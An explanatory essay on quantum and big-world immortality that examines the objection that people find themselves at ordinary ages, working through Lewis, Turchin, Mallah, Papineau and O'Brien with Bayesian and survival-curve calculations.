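# The "why am I not very old?" objection to quantum and big-world immortality

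## Why some people think experience could never end

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a person should always expect to keep having experiences, because some branch of reality contains a version of that person who survives. Big-world immortality is the same claim based on copies of a person in a very large or infinite universe, with or without quantum branching. Neither has many defenders. Turchin (2018) remarks in *Forever and Again* that most scientists who write about the quantum version have felt obliged to disprove it. One attempted disproof is that people find themselves at ages like 34 or 71, which seems odd if almost all of a person's experience lies thousands of years later. The strength of this argument depends a great deal on what the immortality claim means.

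### Branches and the Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its state, and a state can combine several outcomes at once. Physicists call such a combination a superposition. Suppose someone is about to measure a particle in a way that can give only two results, up or down, and that the particle's state is

(1/√2) up + (1/√2) down

The number in front of each result is its amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's absolute value (amplitudes can be complex numbers). Here each amplitude is 1/√2, so each result has a probability of 1/2. Amplitudes of √0.9 and √0.1 would give probabilities of 90% and 10%.

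On the textbook account, measurement collapses the superposition, and only one of the two results happens. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that there is no collapse. On his many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, each in its own branch, and the observer also splits into one who sees up and one who sees down. O'Brien (2025) explains in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that the apparent collapse and randomness come from looking at a deterministic process from a particular place inside it. Each branch's squared amplitude now serves as its weight, or measure. Splitting divides the existing measure among the new branches. After ten fifty-fifty measurements, there are 1,024 different records of results, each with a measure of 1/1,024, and the total is still 1.

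The meaning of the weight is less clear. If both results are certain to occur, 90% cannot be the chance that up happens, and it cannot come from counting branches, since that would give each of the two 50%. Some defenders take the probability of a later branch to be its measure divided by that of the branch it grew from. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) examine the possible ways of recovering the Born rule and argue that, for structural reasons, none can succeed. If they are right, the many-worlds interpretation fails and so does quantum immortality, which depends on it, but the big-world version is unaffected. Everything that follows about branching assumes that they are wrong, and that people in a branching world should base their expectations on measure, at least in ordinary cases.

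### The cat's point of view

Schrödinger's cat sits in a closed box with a radioactive atom and a device that kills the cat if the atom decays. A University of Pittsburgh course text describes how this set-up amplifies a superposition from one atom to the roughly 10²⁵ atoms of the cat. If the superposition doesn't collapse, the result is one branch with a live cat and another with a dead one.

Quantum suicide is the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment from the cat's point of view, with a human subject. In each round, a quantum event has an equal chance of killing the subject instantly or leaving them unharmed. For a bystander, the probability of finding the subject alive is 1/2 after one round and 1/1,024 after ten. The subject can never observe the outcomes in which they die, so any subject who looks back on ten rounds has survived all ten. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct,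 such a subject certainly exists, in a branch of measure 1/1,024.

The physicist Euan Squires concluded, in a book first published in 1986, that the subject should always expect to survive. Hans Moravec and Bruno Marchal published versions soon afterwards, and the cosmologist Max Tegmark made the thought experiment widely known in 1998. Everett may have reached the same conclusion decades earlier, but he never published it, and his biographers disagree about whether he believed it. Both critics and defenders of the reasoning warn against acting on it. Turchin, who is sympathetic, calls the idea one of the strongest arguments against suicide.

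### From the box to every death

The American philosopher David Lewis argued that the thought experiment, though contrived, generalises to ordinary causes of death such as heart disease, where its relevance is not obvious. He made the argument in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a lecture he gave in Australia in June 2001 that was published in 2004, after his death.

The core of the argument was about forty years old by then. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* reproduces a letter of April 2001 in which Lewis traced it to a magazine story he had read around 1960. In the story, as he retold it in a 1998 draft of the lecture, a company claims to sell travel by matter-transmitter but actually makes a duplicate of each customer at the destination and kills the original. Lewis did not find this very wicked, provided the killing was not unpleasant. He thought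 travellers should look forward to what the copy will experience, because the original has no experiences left to look forward to.

The lecture applies the same thought to branching. It starts with a rule that believers in many worlds need anyway, which is to expect each future branch in proportion to its intensity, Lewis's word for squared amplitude. Lewis then argued that nobody should expect to experience being dead "to any degree at all", because nobody experiences it (quoted in the blog post *Expecting Immortality*, 18 November 2007). So the subject should leave out the dead branches and divide all expectation among the branches that contain a survivor. If those branches have a total intensity of L, a surviving branch of intensity w gets a share of w/L. Lewis wrote in the letter that "one surviving branch is good enough", and the cat has one, of intensity 1/2. Its share is 1/2 divided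 by 1/2, which is 1, so the cat should be sure of living.

Ordinary deaths come in because, at bottom, they too depend on quantum events. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, a popular book on many worlds, fills in the physics. An accident that kills somebody has near-twins that do not. One more photon on the retina might have tipped the victim's brain into noticing the danger. Even at the last instant, the random motions of air molecules might add up to a push that softens the blow, at odds that Bruce puts at perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The size of that number makes no difference to Lewis's rule. As long as L is above zero, the shares of the survivors add up to 1, and the victim should expect to be one of them. The same goes for every later danger, without end. (This does assume that no situation ever leaves a person without any physically possible escape, which is easier to believe of accidents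 than of the very distant future of the universe.)

The rule also determines what kind of survival to expect. Suppose an accident leaves the victim dead in branches with 99% of the measure, badly injured in 0.99% and unhurt in 0.01%. Once the dead branches are excluded, the victim should be 99% confident of waking up badly injured. The victim then faces the next danger in a weaker body, and the same reasoning applies again. Lewis ended the lecture by telling his audience to expect mainly "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". The linguist von Fintel (2011), in *Many worlds*, quotes the line as part of "a truly disturbing thought". Lewis compared the prospect to the fate of the Struldbruggs, the immortals in *Gulliver's Travels* who grow old and cannot die.

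Philosophers know this as the "terrifying corollary", and Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, disputes it. So did the physicist David Deutsch, when someone at a seminar asked whether he feared it. Most of the worlds in which he lives to a very great age, he answered, are worlds where medicine has improved and he is in reasonable health. Bruce sees the point but takes little comfort from it in the case of a sudden accident, and Lewis's rule supports him there. What a person should expect at the moment of an accident depends on how people survive that accident, and better medicine elsewhere does not change those proportions. (Tegmark and the philosopher David Wallace expect consciousness to fade out by degrees instead, which raises the separate matter of whether so thin a survival counts.)

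Lewis's conclusion was conditional on there being no collapses, a view he did not favour. His main objection in the lecture was that the view has trouble accounting for probability, an objection that Papineau (2004) tried to answer in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*. Bruce reports, citing people who worked with Lewis, that the idea of endless decay still terrified him, though the letter he wrote two months before the lecture is fairly cheerful. The argument goes from a theory to what someone should expect next. No step depends on Lewis's age at the time, which was 59, so the inference from present age is a separate argument.

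### Copies without branching

The argument that experience could never end doesn't require quantum mechanics. A brain is finite, and presumably has a finite number of states that its owner could tell apart. In a universe that is infinite and random enough, each of those states occurs again and again. Turchin compares minds with simpler things. The number 27 can recur in a group of ships and a group of sheep, and water molecules are everywhere, but a molecule of about a hundred randomly connected atoms might exist only once in the observable universe. A mind is far rarer than that, but in an infinite universe this only means that its nearest copy is farther away. Some copies of a dying person will have exactly the same history up to the last moment, then survive because of some local difference.

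Infinite time would support the idea as well as infinite space. Turchin traces it back to Friedrich Nietzsche's eternal recurrence, the doctrine that everything that happens will happen again, and complains that Nietzsche missed an obvious consequence. If history keeps repeating with variations, some of the repetitions will match a person's life until the moment of death and differ only in that the person survives.

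Turchin also gives the claim an exact form, for which he needs the notion of an observer-moment: a brief stretch of one observer's experience, which one can treat as a unit to count or weigh. He takes the shortest stretch there is, probably some tens of milliseconds, and writes O(I, t) for the observer-moment of person I at time t. Immortality is then the statement that

for every O(I, t) there necessarily exists at least one O(I, t+1).

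If every observer-moment has a successor, nobody has a last one. This claim requires two assumptions. The first is that the universe is so large, in space, time or quantum branches, that the next moment exists somewhere. The second is that the right theory of personal identity is "copy-friendly", so that a moment in a duplicate's life can count as the original person's next moment.

The big-world version depends more heavily on the assumption about identity. Lewis's survivor at least developed from the person who had the accident. A duplicate in a remote region of space has no causal connection with the deceased, so one could reasonably accept the branch survivor as a continuation of oneself but regard the duplicate as a stranger with the same memories. Turchin answers that if identity depends only on information, the number of copies is irrelevant. He allows that if identity depends on measure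 instead, losing measure might carry some probability of death.

If a life consists of observer-moments, one can ask how typical the present one is. The answer depends on the reference class, which is the set of observers or observer-moments from which one treats oneself as randomly drawn. For example, the present moment of a forty-year-old woman is fairly typical of the moments of everybody now alive. It would be an extremely surprising draw from the moments of an endless life if all those moments counted equally. If the class contains only the moments of forty-year-olds, her age is not surprising at all.

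### Existing and expecting

Measure does not appear in Turchin's definition. A successor in a branch of measure 10⁻¹⁰⁰ satisfies it just as well as a successor in a branch of measure 1/2. He acknowledges that the definition hides a claim, namely that the existence of a next moment is enough for immortality, and that this is where most objections arise. Two statements need separating here:

- Some successor always exists.
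- I should expect, with certainty, to be a survivor.

*Expecting Immortality* draws the distinction in terms of branches: on the no-collapse view, we are certainly immortal in the sense that some branch always survives, but we also "die a lot", in the many branches that stop. It remains open whether a person's expectations can include branches that stop. The post uses the example of someone who splits in two like an amoeba, after which one half dies. If that half never wakes, the person has nothing to anticipate there, but if it is awake briefly before dying, some of the person's expectation should go to that moment, with nothing after it. Most real deaths leave such an interval. Lewis could reply that the doomed half will also branch and that a small fraction of it will survive, but his corollary is about the people in that fraction, who are alive and badly hurt.

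O'Brien calls those who expect to survive "immortalists", with Tegmark's 1998 paper as his example, and their opponents "mortalists". His mortalists are the physicist Sean Carroll, Papineau and Wallace, all of whom defend many worlds. They accept that a successor exists but deny that this justifies any special expectation. They see no compelling reason to treat one's own death differently from other outcomes, so they leave the Born rule as it is. On their view, before ten rounds of the fifty-fifty event, the subject and a bystander should both expect the subject to survive to degree 1/1,024. Papineau had already argued in 2003 that even the many-minds interpretation, a relative of many worlds on which it is the observer's mind that divides, gives nobody a reason to "risk death with abandon".

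O'Brien considers the mortalist position tenable, but argues that mortalists who posit nothing beyond the quantum state must either accept extra facts about identity or value, or concede that there is no objective fact about what the subject should expect. The account of identity that suits them best, which goes back to Derek Parfit, holds that there is only psychological continuity and no further fact about which successor is really me. On that account, after an instant death, the survivor is the only person "I" can refer to. O'Brien limits his case to idealised deaths, with no delay between the branching and the subject's awareness of it, and even for these he does not claim to prove that one should expect to survive.

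## What an ordinary age is supposed to show

Arguments about what the word "I" refers to have not settled whether anyone should expect to live forever. The objection from age relies on evidence instead. Everyone knows how old they are, and critics of immortality think that being an ordinary age counts heavily against the claim.

### The steps of the argument

1. If the immortality claim is true, a person's experience never ends.
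2. Almost all the moments of an endless life come at ages far beyond a normal lifespan.
3. A person should reason as if the present moment were a random pick from all the moments of their life.
4. So if the immortality claim is true, a person should expect to find themselves enormously old.
5. In fact, people find themselves at ordinary ages.
6. An ordinary age is just what a person should expect if life ends when it seems to.

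According to the objection, an ordinary age is strong evidence against immortality. Most of the later dispute is about whether very old moments count as much as young ones, and whether the present moment resembles a random pick at all. For now, we will assume that the objection is right about both.

None of the steps involves quantum mechanics, so the objection also applies to the big-world version. In the Physics Forums thread *Quantum Immortality without MWI?*, Physicuser recalls it as an objection to the quantum version: if people could live indefinitely, their moments of survival would outnumber their few normal ones, so they would be less likely to find themselves in a normal moment.

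Another participant in that thread doubted that moments of extreme old age exist. They argued that all branches share the same everyday physics, in which bodies decay, so perhaps no branch contains anyone aged 200. Anyone who disagrees, they said, has to show that the amplitude for such a branch is above zero. A third participant answered that a quantum fluctuation could, with some minute probability, slow or reverse the decay. An amplitude of exactly zero is hard to defend, because a probability as small as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would still mean that some branch contains a survivor. If it could be defended, quantum immortality would be false without the argument from age.

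### The calculation

Take two hypotheses. On one, a life lasts 80 years. On the other, it lasts L = 1,000,000 years at constant measure, so that a year at age 700,000 counts for as much as a year at age 7. The evidence is that a person finds themselves under 80. The probability of this is 1 for the mortal life and 80/1,000,000, or 0.00008, for the "immortal" one. Bayes' rule then gives

odds on immortality afterwards = odds on immortality beforehand × 0.00008

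Even odds (1 to 1) become 0.00008 to 1, a probability of about 0.008%. Someone who starts out 99% sure of immortality has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to 0.00792 to 1, or about 0.8%. A person would have to start out about 99.992% sure to end up undecided after noticing their own age.

It makes no difference whether the person is 34 or 71. The chance of landing in any particular year before 80 is 1/80 on one hypothesis and 1/1,000,000 on the other, so the ratio is the same. The length of the "immortal" life matters a great deal:

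| Length of life, L | Chance of being under 80 | Belief that started at 50% | Belief that started at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 8% | 7.4% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.008% | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000,000 years | 0.000008% | 0.000008% | 0.0008% |

There is no way to pick a moment from an endless life with every year equally likely. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but equal ones would add up to infinity if each were above zero, and to zero if each were zero. The objection therefore has to use a finite L and let it grow. As it does, 80/L shrinks towards zero, and so does belief in immortality, unless it started at complete certainty. A defender of immortality could deny that what holds for ever longer lives also holds for an endless one, but would then need some other way to say how probable it is that an immortal finds themselves young.

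### How the objection developed

The physicist Jacques Mallah, who favours many worlds, did much to develop the objection. On 16 November 1998, James Higgo asked the Everything list, an email group devoted to the idea that all possible universes exist, whether many worlds implies immortality. In his first recorded answer to the claim, which did not mention age, Mallah said it does not, because the total measure of a person's copies falls by the same factor as their apparent chance of survival, as if somebody had killed 50 out of 100 copies.

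Finney (1998), in *Re: Quantum Theory of Immortality*, replied the same day that a person with 100 identical copies would still be alive after losing 50, because there was only ever one consciousness. He imagined a conscious program running in lockstep on 100 computers, and thought it would feel nothing if someone shut half of them down. Counting lost copies would therefore not persuade him, but the argument from age is a stronger objection to his position. If it makes no difference how many copies remain, a lone survivor aged 1,000 counts for as much as the child of 10 did, and this is the constant measure that the calculation relies on.

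The following spring, Mallah (1999) also used age as evidence in *Re: Recent paper on MWI*, a message of 30 April to the same list. Mallah argued that if many worlds made the average observer immortal, this would disprove many worlds, because people's ages look like draws from the usual distribution of lifetimes, not from a distribution for immortals.

Tegmark made a similar concession on his website after press coverage of quantum suicide brought him emails. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) reproduces the comment. Tegmark wrote that if the argument for immortality were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet", so his ordinary age would severely discredit Everett's theory. An ordinary age does not determine whether to reject many worlds or the claim that it implies immortality. Someone convinced of the implication should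 reject many worlds, whereas Mallah keeps many worlds and denies the implication.

### Mallah's general argument

The 2009 paper gives the full version under the title "A General Argument Against Immortality". Mallah defines the effective probability of an observation as the measure of the experiences in which somebody makes it, divided by the total measure. When time matters, he multiplies the number of minds by how long they are conscious.

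He uses an example about a particle to explain how such probabilities can test a theory. On one setting of a device, 90% of an observer's measure will see the result "up", and on the other only 10% will. Bob sees "up" without knowing the setting and guesses the first. If he is wrong, he is in the minority, because the other 90% of his measure saw "down" and guessed correctly. Guessing the setting that makes the observed result more likely is a good rule because most of the people who follow it, by measure, get the right answer.

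Mallah then applies the rule to age. If people had an infinite "afterlife", meaning experience far beyond a normal lifespan, it would contain infinitely more measure than the normal part of their lives. The effective probability of being in the normal part would then be zero, compared with one if there were no afterlife. Since we do find ourselves in the normal part, Mallah concludes that there is no infinite afterlife. A long but finite afterlife would make an ordinary age very improbable but not impossible, so Mallah calls the evidence against that kind strong but not conclusive.

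One objection is that even an immortal is young at some point, and a young immortal who followed this reasoning would reach a false conclusion. Mallah accepts this, but compares being in that position to picking a random number between 0 and 10 and getting exactly π, which has probability zero even though π is as possible a result as any other. He says a method that fails with probability zero is "far more reliable than any of our theories of physics".

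That reliability is of little value, because the rule "if you are under 80, conclude that you are mortal" is wrong whenever an immortal has a use for it. In the million-year life, it misleads a person for the first 80 years. The person avoids the mistake for the other 999,920, but by then they don't need a rule to know that they have outlived their contemporaries.

Still, much the same is true of any good test. A medical test that gives one healthy person in 12,500 a false positive misleads every healthy person who gets one, yet doctors are right to trust it. The comparison is imperfect, because most healthy people never get a false positive, but every immortal is certain to be 34 at some time. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the present moment is like a random pick.

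### Dying by degrees

Tegmark thought the immortality argument had a flaw, so he did not think he should be the oldest man alive. In his view, quantum suicide works because the device forces an abrupt switch from awake to dead, whereas ordinary dying passes through a range of states with less and less self-awareness. He expected his brain cells to give out gradually until the end came as an anticlimax.

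If he is right, the puzzle about age disappears. Suppose a person's awareness halves every year after 80. All the later years then add up to one year of full awareness (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1). A moment picked at random, weighted by awareness, would fall before age 80 with a probability of 80/81, or nearly 99%.

Mallah replied that it would make no difference if the amoeba disappeared completely, because what happens in one branch does not affect the others. A branch in which someone is fully conscious at 150 is the same whether that person is dead or fading in neighbouring branches. He argued that if people are not effectively immortal, this is only because the fully conscious branches have less and less measure as time passes.

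Orzel (2011) makes the same point for a different purpose in *You Will Never Die*. In the branch where Tegmark is immortal, everyone else dies while he survives through a remarkable series of coincidences. Orzel thinks the only reason for someone who accepts the multiverse not to draw this conclusion is the embarrassment of sounding like "a New Age loon".

The mathematician Russell Standish thought that Tegmark had not been arguing against immortality. In an Everything list thread about Mallah's paper, he took the amoeba remark as a description of what quantum immortality might be like (Standish 2009, *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*). He wrote on 6 February that under the theory everyone is guaranteed a "good innings", and that what follows could be senility, rebirth as a different consciousness or some kind of afterlife. Mallah pointed out the next day that Tegmark had used the phrase "final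 death".

Mallah and Orzel are right that fading consciousness in one branch doesn't affect the branches where the person stays fully awake. But Tegmark's reply is better as a claim about what to expect. Lewis's rule excludes only the branches where the person is dead and divides all expectation among the rest. A dimly conscious patient is still alive, so that branch keeps its share. A slowly dying person is fading in almost every branch, so almost all their expectation goes to fading, and at the next step mostly to even dimmer states. The reply is weaker for sudden deaths, which leave few branches where the person survives in a dim state.

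### Why nobody meets a 300-year-old

Quantum immortality doesn't change the death rates that outsiders see. People sometimes overlook this and turn the objection into a prediction about others. They mistakenly argue that if everyone is immortal, there should be some people aged 200 or 300, and there aren't.

Suppose Anna and Ben each survive to 300 in one trillionth of their original measure, and that their survival is independent. Anyone who looks for Anna 300 years after her birth has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding her alive. In nearly all the branches where one of them is 300, the other died long ago, and the survivor is the oldest person around. The absence of 300-year-old neighbours is therefore no evidence against the theory. An immortalist has to explain why they are not 300 themselves. Tegmark's remark about the oldest guy on the planet fits this question because it concerns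 his own age rather than his neighbours'.

The example assumes that Anna's survival and Ben's depend on separate luck. If Anna survives because medicine has learned to stop ageing, Ben probably benefits too, and she won't be the only very old person. Standish likewise denied that an immortal must end up vastly older than everyone else. But this only helps with the comparison between Anna and other people. A random moment of a million-year life would still be very unlikely to fall in its first 80 years.

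Mallah does use other people's ages to work out what age to expect. On 8 February 2009, Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, asked why he was an adult if four-year-olds have more measure than thirty-year-olds. Mallah replied that the difference is small, since perhaps 10% of people die between those ages, and that adulthood lasts longer than childhood. He pointed to the population: "Some children, more adults, basically no super-old folks." If measure follows the Born rule, ordinary death rates show how it decreases with age. But they do not test the view of an immortalist who gives every survivor full weight.

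### Would reaching 140 be evidence?

If being young counts against immortality, being extremely old must count in its favour, because an observation can lower the odds on a hypothesis only if failing to make it would have raised them. The chance of finding oneself over 140 is 99.986% on the million-year hypothesis and tiny on the mortal one.

Reaching a great age is commonly compared to a run of coin flips, with ten heads in a row for reaching 100 and thirty for reaching 140. The chance of thirty in a row is about 1 in a billion, which would be right for a 110-year-old with an even chance of dying in every later year. But over much of adult life, the risk of death doubles every eight years or so. If it kept doubling at that rate from an even chance at 110, reaching 140 would be like getting about 144 heads in a row, a chance of around 1 in 10⁴³.

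Reaching 120 would be very little evidence for immortality, since the longest documented life lasted 122 years and somebody has to be the oldest. At 140, a person would first have to consider other explanations, such as a false birth certificate, an unannounced medical advance or a delusion. Each of these is much more likely than 1 in a billion, so each would make the person's age a good deal weaker as evidence for immortality.

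Any remaining support would be for immortality, not for many worlds as such. A 140-year-old's evidence is that they are 140, not merely that some version of them reached that age, which many worlds would guarantee. Under the Born rule, only a tiny part of a person's measure ever observes being 140. Mallah made this point in 1999 about living to see the year 2100. Anyone who did would simply have been lucky, because the fraction of observers who live that long is no larger with many worlds than without.

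In his 2009 paper, Mallah considers a population of 10 billion people, of whom 200 try quantum suicide at even odds and about 100 survive. The effective probability of being one of the survivors is 100 in 10 billion, or 1 in 100 million, whether there is one world or many, so surviving is no evidence either way. Mallah allows one exception. If the only observer who had ever existed survived many rounds, that would be evidence for many worlds, because a single world would most likely have been left with nobody to notice, whereas many worlds would always contain a survivor. Even this person would have no reason to play again, because another round would still halve their measure.

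*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separately addresses whether having survived such an experiment is evidence for many worlds. O'Brien argues that a defender of many worlds can deny that it is, just as they can deny that one should expect to survive, but that each denial has a drawback.

The two ways of using age can also support opposite conclusions. A person of 35 had perhaps a 96% chance of living that long. If immortality made survival certain, being alive at 35 would favour it by a negligible factor of 1.04. If 35 is instead a random pick from a million-year life, it counts against immortality by a factor of 12,500. The first factor is based on how likely the person was to reach 35, and the second on how likely they were to find themselves at 35 and not later.

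## How much weight the very old moments carry

The calculation that compared 80 years with a million assumed that every year of life counts equally. Many worlds gives little support to that assumption, because a person's versions keep dying, and those who reach 150 have only a tiny fraction of the measure the person had at ten. According to the measure reply, the very old moments exist but have almost no weight, so a typical moment of an endless life is still a young one.

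Paul Almond, who wrote several essays on quantum suicide, made this point with an example about memory loss, which Turchin quotes. Almond argued that someone whose amnesia is so severe that they don't know their age should think it unlikely that they are millions of years old, because all the moments at that age together have so little measure. The reply appeared on the internet forum LessWrong in 2016 with a simpler example. Someone lives to 40, and then a quantum coin either kills them or gives them another 40 years. The first 40 years have full measure and the second 40 have half, so the second 40 count as 20 years. A moment picked by measure therefore falls before the coin toss with a probability of 40/60, or two thirds.

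An obvious complaint is that a thousand-year-old version of this person would still exist and would not feel its low weight. This is compatible with the reply, which concerns only how unusual that version is.

### The survival curve

Let S(t) be the share of a person's original measure that is still alive at age t. If the present moment is like a random pick by measure from the whole life, then

chance of being older than T = (∫ S(t) dt from T to ∞) ÷ (∫ S(t) dt from 0 to ∞)

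Each integral is an area under the survival curve, in units of one year at full measure. A year lived at one thousandth of the original measure adds about nine hours. If measure follows the Born rule, the total area under the curve is the person's life expectancy at birth.

Three invented curves show how much depends on the shape of the tail. In all three, nobody dies before 80, which keeps the sums easy.

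**(a) Constant measure.** S(t) stays at 1 for ever, as the earlier calculation assumed, and the objection has its full force.

**(b) Yearly halving.** S(t) is 1 until 80 and then halves every year. The infinite tail has an area of 1/ln 2, or 1.44 years, so 98.2% of the weight lies under 80. The part after the hundredth birthday adds up to about 43 seconds. Someone who gave even odds to this life and to one that ends at 80 would lower their probability for this life from 50% to 49.6% on noticing that they are an ordinary age. Someone comparing it with a mortalist's version of many worlds would not change their probability at all, because mortalists accept the same curve.

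**(c) A safe state.** At 80, the person dies in all but one millionth of the measure. In the rest, they reach a state where nothing can kill them for a billion years. That tail adds 1,000 years to the weight, so only 80/1,080 of the total, about 7%, lies under 80, and the objection returns.

In the third case, the weight of the very old moments is the share of the measure that reaches safety multiplied by the time it lasts. A millionth of the measure would outweigh the first 80 years if it stayed safe for more than 80 million years, and if the safe state never ended, any share above zero would outweigh them. The total can be infinite even if the measure keeps falling towards zero. Suppose that S(t) is 80/t after age 80, so that half the measure is left at 160 and a tenth at 800. The area under this curve grows without limit. Mallah allows for this when he says that an endless tail is compatible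 with our ages only if its total is finite, as it is with exponential decay.

Ordinary ageing supports the measure reply. Real people die off more slowly after 80 than in (b), but all their years beyond 80 still add up to less than a decade at full measure, and those beyond 110 to almost nothing. The safe states are more doubtful. Turchin expects most lines of survival to end up in a world run by an advanced AI, or in a simulation inside one, and he thinks that measure declines only slowly once a person has survived in some bizarre way. He also says that estimating the probabilities would require a perfect model of the whole multiverse, so nobody can say whether the safe states add almost nothing or far more than an ordinary lifetime.

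A cure for ageing in a single world could also create a safe state, and the same thick tail, without quantum luck. In cases like (c), then, an ordinary age counts as much against optimistic forecasts about medicine as against quantum immortality.

### Living forever without much luck

The LessWrong post *Timeless quantum immortality* tries to explain why the world looks normal to someone who will never die. Lewis's rule discards the dead branches after each danger. The post instead applies the condition of survival to entire lives, comparing all the life paths that never end. A person is more likely to be on a path that needs few coincidences than on one that needs many, because it has more weight. The post therefore concludes, "I expect to live forever but I don't expect to get lucky."

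The author's example is a person who considers using their face to catch a bowling ball falling at terminal velocity. If we wait for the impact and then discard the branches where the person died, the survivors are people the ball almost killed. If we look back from very late in an endless life, nearly all the survivors are people who decided against it and stepped aside.

This is a fair point about the route, but it doesn't explain an ordinary age, because a person on an uneventful endless path still spends almost all of it past 80. It even makes the puzzle worse, since the paths it favours reach a safe state early and with a lot of measure. One commenter remarked sarcastically that the theory also explains why we find ourselves in a world that has already perfected immortality technology. The author had suggested that such a world would need a more complicated universe, but later called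 that argument flawed.

Another critic on the same page objected to combining a timeless view with immortality. The critic argued that, seen from outside time, a person's lifeline "peters out, little by little", and each decrease is a death. On this view, only someone who stays within the subjective view has any excuse for ignoring the parts that died. After an exchange about how branching works, the author granted that the special version fails unless consciousness causes collapse, which is a different interpretation of quantum mechanics.

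### Mallah's dilemma

Mallah uses the measure reply against immortality. He argues that if a person's total measure stays constant as their versions die, people should find themselves enormously old, which they don't. If it instead declines fast enough to fit the ages we observe, the chance of being older than a given age approaches zero as that age increases, which he says is not immortality "in any meaningful sense".

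His second argument against constant measure does not mention old age. Quantum mechanics gives some slight amplitude to any arrangement of particles, including the arrangement in a particular person's brain, even shortly after the Big Bang. If the amount of a person's consciousness doesn't depend on amplitude as long as it isn't zero, that chance-formed brain already had the full amount. The person would in effect have been "born" then, and there would be no reason to expect a typical person to be a product of evolution. For illustration, a constant measure that began near the Big Bang would by now have lasted about 13.8 billion years, and an 80-year life is about six billionths of that.

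Copies in a big world raise a similar problem. Suppose one Bob lived in the distant past, and evolution later produces another Bob on each of a million distant planets. If Bob's total measure never changes, the million later Bobs together have only as much measure as the first one had. Without the first Bob, each of them would presumably have counted as a full person, and it is hard to see why a stranger's life long ago should reduce that to a millionth.

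Constant measure has few other defences. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, considers a similar threat to his belief in an endless afterlife. This is the doomsday argument, which holds that we are unlikely to be among the very earliest humans, so humanity probably has no vast future. Leslie suggests that such reasoning may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion if the world is non-deterministic, and may break down altogether for an infinite sequence of experiences. The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic, so a quantum immortalist can use only the second suggestion. It would protect a strictly endless life, but a life of a billion years would remain as improbable as before.

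The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because it depends on how one defines immortality. If the weight of a person's later moments halves every year, the person is still immortal by Turchin's definition, on which every moment has a successor. But Mallah has shown that the very old moments then contain hardly any of the person's experience. We can't use a person's age to settle whether they should still expect to live through those moments, because both sides predict the same ages.

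### Why counting branches doesn't help

One way to give the very old moments more weight is to count every branch equally, however small its amplitude. A survivor in a branch of measure 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would then count as much as anyone else. Mallah points out that an ordinary harmless measurement would then double the number of observers, because it leaves two branches that each count as much as the whole person did before. He concludes that a person's measure would increase so dramatically over time that they should expect to be very old, and that measuring a particle's spin would create human life just as having a baby does, so failing to do it would be criminal.

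The first problem with counting branches equally arises even for people who die at a normal age. If a life lasted exactly 80 years and its branches doubled once a year, half of all its moments would fall in the last year and 99.9% in the last ten, so hardly anyone would find themselves aged 34. Real branching is vastly faster, which would concentrate the moments even closer to the end. An ordinary age is therefore strong evidence against counting branches equally, whether or not anyone is immortal.

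The Born rule avoids this because splitting divides measure without adding any. *If I care about measure, choices have additional burden*, another LessWrong post, uses this division to argue for immortality. It supposes that quantum splitting cuts a person's measure by 20 orders of magnitude every second, and argues that since nobody minds this, nobody should mind the decline that comes with surviving a danger. The post also mentions the natural answer, that the resulting minds are functionally the same and one can treat them as a single mind. Each successor has less measure than the original, but together they have the same amount. A death lowers that total, which S(t) records.

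### Whether thin survival is survival

If the tail is thin, should anyone expect to experience it? Papineau's *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* contrasts two principles for a person facing a risk. They could weigh only the outcomes that some successor will experience, or weigh every outcome, including those that leave no successor. Joining the cat is sensible only on the first principle, and Papineau finds no good reason to prefer that one.

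One possible reason to ignore the branches where you die is that only experiences have value. Papineau answers that he can care about his secret garden flourishing after his death even if nobody will ever enjoy it. Besides, if a future is valuable because it contains his experiences, a future without them is worth less by comparison. Another possible reason is that the survivor will be certain of having survived. Papineau calls carrying that certainty back to a time before the risk, when half of the measure was still heading for death, "premature renormalization". He accepts that the risk would disappear if branches existed only where there were minds to experience them, because there would be no dead branches to weigh, but most versions of many worlds don't limit branches in this way.

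Wallace agrees with him but, according to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument. Instead, he offers a reductio. If people should expect to survive because nobody can experience oblivion, they should expect to survive in a single world too. O'Brien thinks this misses a difference between the two cases, because the experience ends if there is a single world, whereas somebody goes on having it if there are many.

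O'Brien himself proposes that "What should I expect?" combines two questions. The first is what will happen, and there the Born rule applies to deaths as it does to everything else. The second is where I will find myself, which he reads as a question about living successors only. He compares it to asking what kind of home one could give a child. The answer depends on what one would earn and where one would live if the child existed, so childless futures are excluded rather than counted as zero. He also rejects the charge of premature renormalization, because it assumes that there are objective probabilities for the person's expectations to match. In many worlds there are only intensities, and the dispute is about how to turn them into expectations.

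The survival curve shows how little the two questions conflict. In case (b), someone of 80 has about one millionth of their measure left at 100, so they should expect almost certainly to be dead by then. If they are asked what they will experience at 100, given that they have a successor there, they can leave out the branches in which they are dead. Both answers are correct, but the second assumes survival, so it gives no information about whether they will survive, which is what people wanted to know.

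Mallah argues that surviving in only a small fraction of branches doesn't benefit the survivors either. Suppose the gun in a quantum suicide wounds its victims, who take several minutes to bleed to death. During those minutes it is obvious that the experiment was a bad idea. Once the victims have died, the survivors are physically identical to the survivors of an instant version, so a quicker death can't leave them better off. Tegmark would exclude the slow version, since he thinks quantum suicide works only if the event is truly quantum and death comes before the victim can be aware of it. But this restriction also excludes most real deaths, and so removes most of the very old moments that the age objection needs.

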